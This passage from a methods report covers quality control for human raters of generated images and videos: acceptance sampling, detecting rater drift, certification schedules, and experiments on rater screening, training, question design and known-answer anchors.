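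The choice between blind ratings and open inspection therefore depends on the purpose. Measuring how often raters make mistakes requires blind ratings, because open inspection will probably underestimate the error rate.

The re-check that takes the least work covers only disputed images. If three raters are each right 90% of the time on a two-way question and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 27% of images and all be wrong on only 0.1%, so reviewing the disputes catches nearly every error. This works much less well on faults that are hard to see. If each rater has a 60% chance of overlooking an extra finger, all three will miss it 22% of the time, and the image won't be re-checked because they agree.

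The error rate among disputed images is also a poor guide to the overall error rate, because disputed images are not typical. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) give the same warning about items flagged by error-finding software and recommend estimating quality from random samples.

### How many ratings to sample

If a share p of a rater's scores are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

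1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 5% error rate, 59 images give a 95% chance. A handy approximation for other error rates is n ≈ 3/p.

| True error rate | Chance of finding an error in 20 images | In 59 images | In 100 images | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 63% | 299 |
| 2% | 33% | 70% | 87% | 149 |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 99% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 29 |

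An error-free sample of 59 is good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but a batch of 1,000 images could still contain dozens of errors. The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every error. An inspector who misses half of them, perhaps because the first score looked reasonable, effectively halves p, and the sample needed at a 5% error rate rises from 59 to 119.

Small batches need slightly fewer inspections, because each time the inspector checks an image and finds no error, the errors must be among fewer remaining images. In a batch of 200 images with 10 errors, checking 51 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Klie and colleagues recommend the exact calculation, which uses the hypergeometric distribution, whenever the sample is more than about a tenth of the batch.

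### Accepting and rejecting batches

Finding one error in a sample doesn't tell organisers what to do with the batch. Klie and colleagues borrow a method called acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check deliveries of equipment. An inspector checks n items and accepts the batch if at most c of them are wrong. To choose n and c, the organisers set an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one. They also set two risks: α, the chance of rejecting a batch with the acceptable rate, and β, the chance of accepting a batch with the unacceptable rate. If X is the number of errors in the sample, the plan must satisfy

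P(X ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α at the acceptable rate, and P(X ≤ c) ≤ β at the unacceptable rate.

With rates of 1% and 5% and both risks at 5%, the smallest plan for a large batch is to check 181 images and allow up to four errors. The table compares this with checking 59 images and allowing none.

| True error rate of the batch | Passes with 59 checked, no errors allowed | Passes with 181 checked, up to 4 errors allowed |
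|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% |
| 3% | 17% | 37% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

Both plans stop 95% of the bad batches, but the smaller one also rejects almost half of the good ones, so it requires more work if a failed batch has to be rated again. For a batch of 1,000 images with a 1% error rate, the smaller plan requires 59 inspections and an average of 447 new ratings, while the larger plan requires 181 inspections and an average of 36 new ratings.

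Inspecting in two stages saves some of this work. For the same two error rates and risks, an inspector can check 102 images, accept the batch if at most one is wrong, and reject it if five or more are. Otherwise, the inspector checks another 102 and accepts the batch if at most four of the 204 are wrong. With a 1% error rate, this takes 129 inspections on average instead of 181.

Estimating the error rate takes a larger sample than acceptance sampling, which doesn't produce an estimate. Estimating a rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 images by the usual approximation. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling could give similar guarantees with up to 50% fewer inspections than estimation.

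The benefit of rejecting a batch depends on who rates it the second time. If the new ratings are free of errors, the 181-image plan keeps the average error rate after checking at or below about 1.4%. If the same people re-rate the batch with the same misunderstanding, the error rate does not change.

Organisers should also avoid mixing raters in a batch. Suppose nine raters get 1% of their images wrong and a tenth gets 20% wrong. If they contribute equally, the batch has an error rate of 2.9% and passes the 181-image plan 39% of the time. A sample of 20 images from the tenth rater would contain at least one error 99% of the time.

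### Re-rating old images to measure drift

Random re-checks show how good the ratings are now. To find out whether standards have changed, organisers can take images that the panel scored months ago, hide them among the new ones and compare the two sets of scores. Like repeated items, these images need no reference scores, so the comparison can show that a panel has become stricter, but not which standard is better.

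Essay-scoring programmes call this trend scoring. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), describes a programme that did it every year. Staff mixed current answers with 2,000 from the previous three years, including at least 25 from each point on a five-point scale. They flagged drift if the old answers that had originally received the same score now averaged more than 0.25 above or below it.

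This rule can indicate drift when nothing has changed. For example, suppose 50 images deserve a 4 and 50 deserve a 5, and raters give the deserved score 80% of the time and the other score 20% of the time. The first round produces 50 scores of 5, 40 for images that deserve a 5 and 10 for images that deserve a 4. When equally good raters score those 50 images again, they give a 5 to 32 of the 40 and 2 of the 10, and a 4 to the other 16.

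| Images re-rated | Mean first score | Mean second score |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 first scored 5 | 5.00 | 4.68 |
| The 50 first scored 4 | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| All 100 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

If the panel re-rates only the images that first scored 5, it seems to have become stricter by a third of a point because of regression to the mean. Some of those images first scored too high by chance, and that chance error does not carry over to the second rating.

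The size of the effect depends on reliability. If a single rating has reliability ρ and the average score is μ, images that first scored x should average about

μ + ρ(x − μ)

the second time. With an average of 3.5 and a reliability of 0.5, images that first scored 5 will fall to 4.25 without any drift. Essay scores are usually more reliable, but even at 0.8, answers that first scored 5 on a scale with an average of 3 would fall to 4.6. This is well beyond the 0.25 limit in the ETS example.

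A random sample of the old images avoids the problem because the rises and falls cancel out. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a version of this method in which raters re-score a representative sample. The difference between the averages is the drift, which organisers can use to adjust the new scores. However, a random sample may contain very few images with rare scores. A panel that seldom gives a 1 would learn little about whether its raters still recognise an image that deserves it, which is a good reason to include extra images from the ends of the scale.

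Choosing images by their first score also distorts agreement statistics. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed this for percent agreement and the t-test, a standard test of the difference between two averages. Reweighting the results to match the original mix of scores corrects the expected values, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

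McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, found the same problem with Cohen's kappa. In their example, raters always repeat 90% of first scores of 1 and 60% of first scores of 0. If 80% of the re-rated items first scored 1, agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.50. If 90% did, agreement rises to 87% but kappa falls to 0.41. If 70% did, agreement falls to 81% but kappa rises to 0.525. Someone who looked at only one of these statistics could conclude that the raters had become better or worse, when only the mix of items had changed, and the other statistic would suggest the opposite.

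### Testing for drift when images are chosen by score

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example of how the usual test, a paired t-test comparing each item's two scores, fails. Items can score 1 or 2, and the second score is a coin toss whatever the first one was. The raters behave in exactly the same way each time, but the test result changes with the mix of first scores in the sample. If 50 items first scored 1 and 50 first scored 2, both rounds average 1.5 and there is no sign of drift. If 90 of the 100 items first scored 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and t is 6.83, which looks like overwhelming evidence that raters have become stricter. If 80 of the items first scored 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and t is −4.66, so the raters seem to have become more lenient.

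The paired test assumes that the pairs of scores are a random sample from all the pairs the panel could produce. But the organisers chose how many items with each first score to include, which fixed the average first score and left only the second scores free to vary.

The solution is to compare images with the same first score, using second ratings from both periods:

1. During the original scoring, have a second rater score some of the images independently.
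2. Later, have the current raters score a sample of old images.
3. For each first score k, compare the original second ratings of images that first scored k with the later ratings of images that first scored k. These are two separate groups, so the test is one for independent groups.
4. Combine the results for all values of k into one statistic.

Regression to the mean affects both groups equally and cancels out. In the example with 100 images, those that first scored 5 would average 4.68 in both an immediate second rating and a later one if the raters' standards had not changed, so the difference would be zero. If the raters had become stricter and the later ratings averaged 4.50, the comparison would show the true change of 0.18 instead of an apparent fall of 0.5.

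The version that did best overall combines the differences as

E = Σ wₖ(x̄ₖ − ȳₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

where x̄ₖ and ȳₖ are the average original second rating and the average later rating of images that first scored k, sₖ is the standard error of their difference, and wₖ is how common the score k was in the original scoring. If nothing has changed, E roughly follows a standard normal distribution. Donoghue and Sgammato also tried versions based on Cliff's d, which uses only the order of the scores. It is the share of pairs in which a score from one group is higher than a score from the other, minus the share in which it is lower.

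The simulation tested the methods on scores generated under 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 runs of each. The scales had two to five points, the samples ranged from 50 to 1,000 items, and the later raters were stricter, more lenient or equally strict. Items were sampled in proportion to the original scores, in equal numbers from each score, or half and half.

The paired t-test gave far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of items from each score, and usually too many with the half-and-half sample. It worked properly with the proportional sample. The conditional tests had average false-alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.2% with all three kinds of sample, below the usual 5%. Their rates reached 8% to 10% in a few individual conditions, nearly all with only 50 items.

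The six conditional tests detected real changes 75% to 79% of the time on average. E had the highest rate, at 79%, and the matching version of Cliff's d reached 78%. These averages depend on the mix of conditions in the simulation, so they don't predict the detection rate for any particular panel. Detection was almost certain for the largest shifts in strictness but much less reliable for small shifts with 50 items. The simulated score boundaries were evenly spaced, which Donoghue and Sgammato say may have favoured the versions based on averages over those based on Cliff's d.

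An image panel that collects three independent ratings per image already has the original second ratings that the method requires. A panel that collects one rating per image has to plan to collect second ratings at the time of the original ratings, because later ones may reflect different standards. Alternatively, the panel can re-rate a proportional sample, for which the ordinary paired test is good enough.

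### How often to certify

Re-certification compares raters' scores with reference scores, so it can avoid both the pull of a visible first score and regression to the mean. Its main weakness is that it doesn't check raters between tests, so when a rater fails, every rating since the last pass is in doubt. ETS says that the right interval depends on the type of test, the scoring method, the stakes and the raters' experience, and advises programmes to collect evidence for their choice.

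Suppose a rater scores R images a week and takes a test every T weeks, and that each test has a chance s of catching a rater whose work has suddenly declined. The decline comes halfway between two tests on average, and the rater may slip through one or more tests after that. The expected number of images between the decline and the failed test is

R × T × (1/s − ½)

The table applies this to a rater who scores 200 images a week and falls from 90% to 70% accuracy. All three schedules use an average of 10 test images a week.

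| Schedule | Fails with | Chance of catching the decline in one test | Images rated before it is caught | Chance that a rater still at 90% fails at least once in 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images every week | 4 or more errors | 35% | about 470 | 10% |
| 20 images every 2 weeks | 5 or more errors | 76% | about 325 | 16% |
| 40 images every 4 weeks | 8 or more errors | 94% | about 450 | 8% |

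With a fixed number of test images, weekly and four-weekly tests detect a decline about equally well. The weekly tests come sooner but are short and usually miss the decline, while the longer four-weekly tests rarely miss it but come later. Fortnightly tests catch it sooner but cause more false alarms. Changing how the images are divided among tests therefore makes only a moderate difference, and the panel needs more test images to do much better.

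The rule is different for gradual drift. If a rater's strictness changes by g points a week and the panel can tolerate a bias of D points, the rater reaches the limit after D/g weeks, which is a natural interval between tests. Each test also needs enough images to detect a shift of D. With a random error of 0.9 points, the formula for graded anchors gives about 20 images for a shift of half a point and 80 for a quarter of a point. At a drift of 0.05 points a week, a limit of half a point therefore requires about 20 test images every 10 weeks, while a limit of a quarter of a point requires about 80 every 5 weeks, or eight times as many per week. In general, the number of test images per week is proportional to g/D³.

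Organisers seldom know g when a panel starts, so they can begin with frequent tests and space them out if scores on hidden anchors stay stable. Raters may also forget the criteria during long breaks between scoring sessions, so ETS recommends retraining them afterwards.

To show whether a rater's accuracy has declined, each certification test has to be as hard as the one before it. If a rater scores 90% on one set of images and 80% on the next, the rater may have become less accurate or the second set may have been harder. Reusing the same set keeps the difficulty constant but lets raters remember the answers. Hidden anchor items are still useful between tests because raters may try harder on a test than in ordinary work.

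After a failed check, organisers must decide how to handle the ratings made since the last pass. ETS suggests checking a sample of them or replacing them all. Sampling 20 images from each week can show roughly when a large decline began, so the panel can keep good work from before it. Holding back results until the next check also reduces the number of faulty ratings released. *Training and testing*, from the British exam board OCR, describes daily checks on a sample of each reviewer's exam re-marking, timed so that staff can redo faulty reviews before schools receive the results.

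## Controlled comparisons with people rating generated images

Few experiments have varied how raters of generated images qualify or train while keeping the images the same. Otani and colleagues came closest to testing entry checks this way, in a pilot they ran before their main comparison of text-to-image models.

### Entry filters on the same 200 images

Otani and colleagues used 200 images with everyday captions. Half were real photographs, and Stable Diffusion had generated the other half. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave each image three ratings for realism and for match to the caption, and no worker could rate more than 40 images. The researchers posted the job four times on the same day with different entry filters:

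- Basic. Workers had to have completed more than 5,000 tasks, with at least 99% of them approved.
- Location. Workers also had to be in an English-speaking country.
- Skill test. Workers also had to give English as their first language and answer two simple quiz questions correctly.
- Vetted workers. Workers needed Amazon's "Masters" status, which the company grants for good performance by criteria it does not publish. The other filters did not apply.

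| Entry filters | Alpha, realism | Alpha, match | Median time per image | Mean realism, generated images | Mean realism, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 s | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Basic and location | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 s | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Basic, location and skill test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 s | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Vetted workers | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 s | 2.65 | 4.58 |

Alpha for match was 0.40 with the skill test and 0.26 without it, but alpha for realism was about the same. This is plausible for a test that partly checks English, because someone who reads English poorly can still tell a photograph from a generated image but can't compare either with a caption.

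If alpha is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that the gain in agreement is equivalent to using 1.9 times as many raters, so three workers who had passed the test would be about as reliable as six who had not taken it. But the test shrank the pool of workers so much that collecting the ratings took longer, although the paper does not say by how much. Otani and colleagues chose the vetted workers for their main study because they agreed more and did not slow the work down.

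Screening also changed the result of the comparison. Photographs beat generated images for realism by about one point among workers who passed only the basic filters, and by almost two points among vetted workers. The first group rated quickly and generously, and a study that relied on them would have made Stable Diffusion look much closer to photography than it was. Most of this change came with the location filter. The gap was 1.60 points without the skill test and 1.61 with it.

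The design can't isolate the effect of each filter. Otani and colleagues did not assign workers to the four jobs at random, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the filters. They used the skill test only together with the location filter, and the vetted workers only without either. The groups may also have been small. Each worker could rate at most 40 images, so 600 ratings required at least 15 people, and there is no evidence that many more took part.

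Chance also affects these comparisons. For 200 images with three ratings each, the usual formula for the standard error of an intraclass correlation gives a 95% margin of about ±0.09 on each alpha and ±0.12 on the difference between two. The skill test's gain of 0.14 for match is barely larger than the margin on a difference, while the location filter's gain of 0.28 for realism is more than twice that margin. The true margins are wider because the formula doesn't account for differences between groups of workers.

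Groups of raters can differ a lot in how well they agree, even under the same rules. For *CROC* (2025), a benchmark for automatic measures of how well images match text, workers from the recruitment site Prolific rated 2,000 text-image pairs in 26 batches with attention checks. Alpha per batch ranged from −0.05 to 0.656, with a median of 0.404. Three in-house raters reached 0.604 on a subset. The batches contained different images, so differences between raters explain only part of the range.

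### Training the raters

The closest test of training used generated videos. In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), raters chose the better of two videos on six criteria. Untrained laboratory raters saw only a short question for each criterion. Trained laboratory raters and a group of vetted Mechanical Turk workers first read detailed guidelines with worked examples. Five people from each group judged every pair.

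| Criterion | Alpha among untrained lab raters | Alpha among trained lab raters | Alpha of untrained lab raters mixed with vetted workers | Alpha of trained lab raters mixed with vetted workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 | 0.185 | 0.411 |
| Consistency over time | 0.178 | 0.288 | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| Motion | 0.164 | 0.321 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.069 | 0.327 |
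| Ethics | 0.055 | 0.107 | −0.057 | 0.100 |
| Personal preference | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.281 |

Agreement was higher with training on every criterion, though it stayed low. The trained raters, unlike the untrained ones, ranked the five video models in the same order as the vetted workers. But the vetted workers had studied the same guidelines, so the match may only mean that both groups had learned the same definitions. The gain on personal preference also suggests this. Guidelines can't make people's tastes more alike, but these told raters to consider the other five criteria when stating a preference.

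With five people in each lab group, one unusual rater could noticeably change these figures. If the trained raters were the same people as the untrained ones, they had already seen the videos.

Longer training may achieve more. In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained 20 graduate-level raters on generated videos of robots and human hands. The raters completed four rounds of 100 practice videos each, and reviewers gave them feedback on their disagreements.

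| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 32.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| At most one point apart | 76.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 92.1% |
| Average gap in points | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The average gap hardly changed after the first round of feedback, and more than half of the improvement came in the last round. A panel that stopped after one round might have concluded that training did not help.

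These percentages don't correct for chance. Two people who each picked 2, 3 or 4 at random would give the same score 33% of the time and be within one point 78% of the time, which is close to the first-round results. If they picked at random between two neighbouring scores, they would match half the time and always be within one point. Raters can therefore seem to improve just by using less of the scale. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the scores in the finished benchmark cover the full range. But the last set of practice videos may have been easier, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

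Random assignment is more common in experiments where people try to tell generated images from real ones. This task differs from rating quality, but each image has a correct answer, so researchers can measure accuracy as well as agreement.

In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned online participants (524 after exclusions) to two kinds of training in spotting generated faces. General training covered five image generators in a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Specific training covered only the generator the participant would be tested on, with a shorter video and five questions. The table shows accuracy on single images.

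| Generator | General training, before and after | Specific training, before and after | Extra gain from specific training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5%, 67.6% | 58.0%, 68.4% | −0.7 |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3%, 72.0% | 65.1%, 79.2% | 7.4 |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8%, 77.3% | 70.0%, 83.3% | 8.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0%, 81.2% | 89.4%, 97.4% | 14.8 |
| GPT-5's image generator (2025) | 75.1%, 75.7% | 82.0%, 93.9% | 11.3 |

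The changes from before to after are hard to interpret on their own, because the second test used new images and every participant received some training. The last column is more reliable because both groups saw the same images for each generator, so a harder second test would have affected them equally.

General training did not improve accuracy on GPT-5 images and was followed by a fall in accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images. Guo and colleagues suggest that the general cues were a poor fit for the Stable Diffusion images. A panel trained on last year's typical flaws could have the same problem with a new model. The training seemed to last, as accuracy had not fallen significantly among the 342 people who returned five months later.

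In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk on typical flaws, and judged another 40. One group saw image set A before the talk and set B after, and the other group saw them in the opposite order, so any difference in difficulty between the sets should cancel out.

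The paper reports a gain of 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), but this figure is the difference between the two groups' gains. In the paper's regression table, accuracy rose from 72% to 73% in one group and from 68% to 78% in the other, an average gain of about 5.5 points.

The same recalculation gives a gain of about 8 points on generated images and 3 on photographs, although the paper concludes that the training mainly helped with photographs. A separate analysis that does average over both orders still provides good evidence that the training worked, showing a significant improvement in telling the two kinds apart (p = 0.003).

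*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) suggests that its ten practice trials with feedback were too few for people to learn from their errors. Explaining how image generators work did not improve accuracy either.

### Clearer questions and harder prompts

Zhang and colleagues' guidelines for their trained raters mostly explained what each criterion meant. Organisers can also put some of that explanation in the question itself. In the same pilot as the filter experiment, Otani and colleagues compared the general and specific wordings described earlier, using the location filter for both. The specific wording improved agreement on realism and match.

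The result for match is easier to interpret than the result for realism. Raters judged how well the image fitted the caption in both versions, but the specific version described more exactly how much of the caption each score required. For realism, raters judged overall quality in the general version and whether the image looked AI-generated or real in the specific one. Half the images were real photographs, so raters may simply have found the specific question easier to answer.

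Agreement also depends on the prompts. In the main study, vetted workers answered the specific questions about three sets of images:

| Prompts | Real photographs included | Alpha, realism | Alpha, match |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Captions (everyday scenes) | Yes | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| PartiPrompts (a benchmark set) | No | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| DrawBench (long texts, rare words, misspellings) | No | 0.13 | 0.19 |

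Otani and colleagues attribute the low agreement on DrawBench to its difficult prompts. For realism, the lack of photographs in the DrawBench set is an equally good explanation, because alpha falls when images differ less. In the COCO set, photographs averaged 4.49 and the four models averaged between 1.77 and 3.09. The variance of these five averages is 0.89, compared with 0.16 for the four models' averages on DrawBench.

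A rough calculation suggests that leaving out the photographs could account for most or all of the fall in alpha for realism. If images differ only by source and raters make equally large random errors on both sets, an alpha of 0.41 on COCO implies an error variance of 0.89 × 0.59 / 0.41 = 1.28. On DrawBench, the same raters would have an alpha of 0.16 / (0.16 + 1.28) = 0.11, close to the observed 0.13. If images from the same source also differ in true quality, with a variance of 0.2, the predicted alpha rises to 0.19.

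This explanation does not work for match. PartiPrompts had no photographs either, and the models' averages were about as close together as on DrawBench, yet alpha for match was 0.40. The difficulty of the prompts is a more likely cause. Carelessness may also have contributed, since raters spent a median of 14 seconds on each DrawBench task and 18 on each task in the other two sets, although the DrawBench tasks should have taken longer.

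Agreement between raters also differed between items in other studies. For *What You See is What You Read?* (2023), workers who had taken a five-example qualification test judged whether images matched texts from several collections. They agreed least on DrawBench and most on a collection based on COCO. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 raters checked statements about 600 images, with three raters per image. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.73 for statements that something was present and 0.60 for statements that something was absent. All three raters agreed on 88.3% of the positive statements and 70.2% of the negative ones.

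### Breaking a judgment into parts

In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) compared rating methods using the same six professional annotators, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning. Because all six took part in every condition, differences between people can't explain the results. For each kind of judgment, they rated images three models generated from 30 prompts.

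| Judgment | Method | Alpha (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual flaws | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 (0.27–0.50) |
| Visual flaws | Marking the flawed regions | 0.82 (0.56–0.89) |
| Text in the image | Correct or not | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) |
| Text in the image | Graded score | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) |
| Text in the image | Checking each word | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) |
| Landmarks, styles and named characters or products | Yes, no or unsure | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) |
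| Landmarks, styles and named characters or products | Yes, no or unsure, with reference images | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) |
| Landmarks, styles and named characters or products | Graded score, with reference images | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) |

Raters marked flaws by painting over the parts of the image that looked wrong, and the score was the share of pixels they painted. The gain over the 1-to-5 scale is the largest in the study, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. But the methods measure different things. A sixth finger may ruin a portrait, yet it covers far fewer pixels than a slightly smeared sky, which may not matter.

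A few badly flawed images can also dominate alpha when the score is an area. Suppose two raters mark ten images. On nine, one rater marks nothing and the other marks 1% of the image. On the tenth, which shows a deformed crowd, they mark 30% and 28%. Alpha is 0.99, although the raters disagreed about whether nine of the ten images had any flaw. Without the tenth image, alpha would be negative. The wide confidence interval for marking, from 0.56 to 0.89, may have the same cause.

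Eldesokey and colleagues also found that extreme disagreements, where the highest and lowest scores are at least 40% of the scale apart, fell from 62.2% of images to none. That gap is two points on a scale from 1 to 5, but for marked areas it is 40% of the whole image. In their later comparison of four models, the average marked area was about half a percent of the image or less. The prompts in the experiment were chosen to provoke flaws, so the marked areas there were probably larger, but raters could still disagree badly without coming near the 40% threshold.

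For text, raters checked each requested word and also marked any gap where extra text had appeared. The score is

max(0, correct words − gaps with extra text) / requested words

If a sign should read "FRESH BREAD DAILY" but reads "FRESH FRESH BREAD DALY", two words are correct and one gap contains extra text, so the score is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Checking words clearly beat the choice between correct and incorrect, but its advantage over the graded score is less certain because the intervals overlap. Counting every word and gap as a separate item gives an alpha of 0.96, which isn't comparable with the figures for whole images.

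The test with reference images addressed raters' lack of knowledge. When raters had to decide from memory whether an image showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named character, 63% of their answers were "unsure". Showing three automatically found reference images beside the generated one reduced this to 2.5%. Agreement also rose, but this gain is less certain because the intervals for all three methods overlap. As with the shared evidence in *KnowVis*, a wrong reference image could lead all six raters to the same mistake.

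The experiment has other limits. The researchers raised the number of prompts per judgment from 20 to 30 because the estimates were unstable. They report that the larger sample clearly separated the intervals of competing methods, but adding data after seeing unclear results makes a chance difference more likely to look real. To imitate ordinary crowd work, they gave raters minimal instructions, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap between methods. Even with reference images, raters without an art background had trouble judging style.

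Detailed methods also take more work. In one rating template from *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, raters mark every word of the prompt as aligned, not aligned or unsure, so a 30-word prompt needs 30 judgments. A panel might collect several simple scores in the same time, so a fair test would give each method equal rater time.

### Screening compared with task design

The last column of the table gives a rough comparison of these gains. It uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how many times more raters a panel would need to get the same improvement without the change.

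| Change | Alpha before | Alpha after | Equivalent number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: location filter, realism | 0.11 | 0.39 | 5.2 times |
| Screening: location filter, match | 0.10 | 0.26 | 3.2 times |
| Screening: skill test, realism | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.9 times |
| Screening: skill test, match | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1.9 times |
| Training: guidelines and examples, video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 | 1.8 times |
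| Training: guidelines and examples, match | 0.145 | 0.236 | 1.8 times |
| Task: specific questions, realism | 0.18 | 0.39 | 2.9 times |
| Task: specific questions, match | 0.07 | 0.26 | 4.7 times |
| Task: marking flaws instead of scoring them | 0.39 | 0.82 | 7.1 times |
| Task: checking words instead of grading the text | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.9 times |
| Task: reference images and graded scores | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.0 times |

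The location filter produced the largest gain from screening, in a pool that had included many fast and careless workers. An expert panel has usually excluded such people already, so the skill test better indicates what further screening might add. The gain from the skill test was about as large as the smaller gains from changing the task. Rewriting the questions helped more than the skill test on both criteria, and it only has to be done once, while every new rater has to take a test.

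The multiples are imprecise, especially when the starting alpha is close to zero. If the true alpha for match with the general questions was 0.12 instead of 0.07, the gain from specific questions would be equivalent to using 2.6 times as many raters, not 4.7. Several of the task changes also altered what raters judged. For example, adding more raters who give scores from 1 to 5 would never produce a measure of flawed area.

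None of these experiments varied both the raters and the task. Otani and colleagues tested the filters only with the specific questions, and tested the questions only on workers who had passed the location filter. Eldesokey and colleagues tested only experts. Specific questions might make a skill test less necessary, because fewer people would misread them, or more useful, because lack of skill would then cause a larger share of the remaining disagreement. An experiment to find out would need to randomly assign tested and untested raters to vague and specific questions about the same images.

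## Experiments with known-answer and repeated items in image and video rating

Raters may get hidden anchor items right without doing the task, a problem that sample-size calculations don't cover. The clearest evidence comes from video rating. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (Naderi and Cutler, 2025) describes online workers who passed the anchors but rated other clips inconsistently. The workers watched an original video and a processed copy, and scored one against the other from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better).

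Naderi and Cutler invited back 26 workers whose earlier ratings had looked suspicious and gave them four versions of the anchors. Three people failed at least one anchor in every version, as careless raters would. Fifteen passed three versions but failed the fourth, which they could answer correctly only from the picture. These fifteen had apparently been passing the old anchors without comparing the pictures.

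The next test used two sets of redesigned anchors, one to screen submissions and the other only to measure the accuracy of the remaining raters. The screening rejected 38.8% of submissions, so a study that wants 30 usable submissions would have to collect about 49. The remaining raters passed the second set 97.5% of the time. This is good evidence that they were looking at the videos, but weaker evidence that they could judge subtle differences, because anchors of this kind have obvious answers.

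### How poor anchors changed a result

The same test included 40 clips compressed with H.264, a common video format, at three levels. Level 0 loses essentially nothing, level 17 is light compression and level 28 is heavier. The table gives the average score of the compressed copy against the original, with 95% margins.

| Anchors used for screening | Level 0 | Level 17 | Level 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
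| None | 0.738 ± 0.077 | −1.601 ± 0.126 | −1.618 ± 0.092 |
| Old set | −0.016 ± 0.047 | −1.915 ± 0.122 | −2.008 ± 0.080 |
| New set | 0.023 ± 0.085 | −0.091 ± 0.124 | −0.188 ± 0.900 |

(The last margin is about ten times the others and is probably a misprint for 0.090.)

Without anchors, the undamaged copies scored 0.74 points higher than the originals, when they should have scored the same. The old anchors corrected this, which would have reassured anyone checking the results, but light compression still scored almost two points below the original on a scale that only goes down to −3. With the new anchors, raters could not reliably tell light compression from the original. An engineer who trusted the old anchors would have used a lot of bandwidth to fix a problem that viewers can't see.

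The old anchors also narrowed the margins at all three levels, but moved the score for light compression 0.3 points further from zero. Screening with them probably removed people who clicked at random and kept those who shared a systematic error, so the results became more precise but less accurate. Collecting more ratings would have made this worse. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) uses pairs of identical pictures as one of its two kinds of known-answer question. Such pairs would probably not have exposed the problem either, because the old group's average for undamaged copies was already right.

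Naderi and Cutler do not report a laboratory test of these clips, or say whether the three rows come from separate groups of workers. Part of the support for the new figures is engineers' expectation that such light compression is invisible. Still, the differences between the rows are far too large to be due to chance.

Anchors can also miss raters who are honest but can't see the material properly. In another of the experiments, about two thirds of the 46 workers watched through a remote desktop, which compresses the video again. After the usual data cleaning, their scores still differed significantly from the other workers' at six of seven levels of blur and five of nine levels of freezing. They missed even severe freezes. Similarly, a rater judging images on a small, dim screen could see a missing arm but not the garbled lettering on a badge.

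Naderi and Cutler then repeated the whole test five times on each of two platforms, with different people every time. They used the new anchors and screened out remote-desktop users.

| | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of raters per run | 21 | 157 |
| Inter-rater reliability | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between runs, single clips | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Correlation between runs, types and levels of damage | 0.99 | 0.99 |

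These figures are high partly because the clips ranged from barely to badly damaged. They reflect all the checks together, since every run included the anchors and the remote-desktop screening. Ratings agreed slightly less between the two platforms (0.94 for single clips) than between repeated runs on the same platform. Raters on Prolific also judged freezes more harshly, a difference that repeating the test on one platform would not have revealed.

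### Comparisons with and without checks

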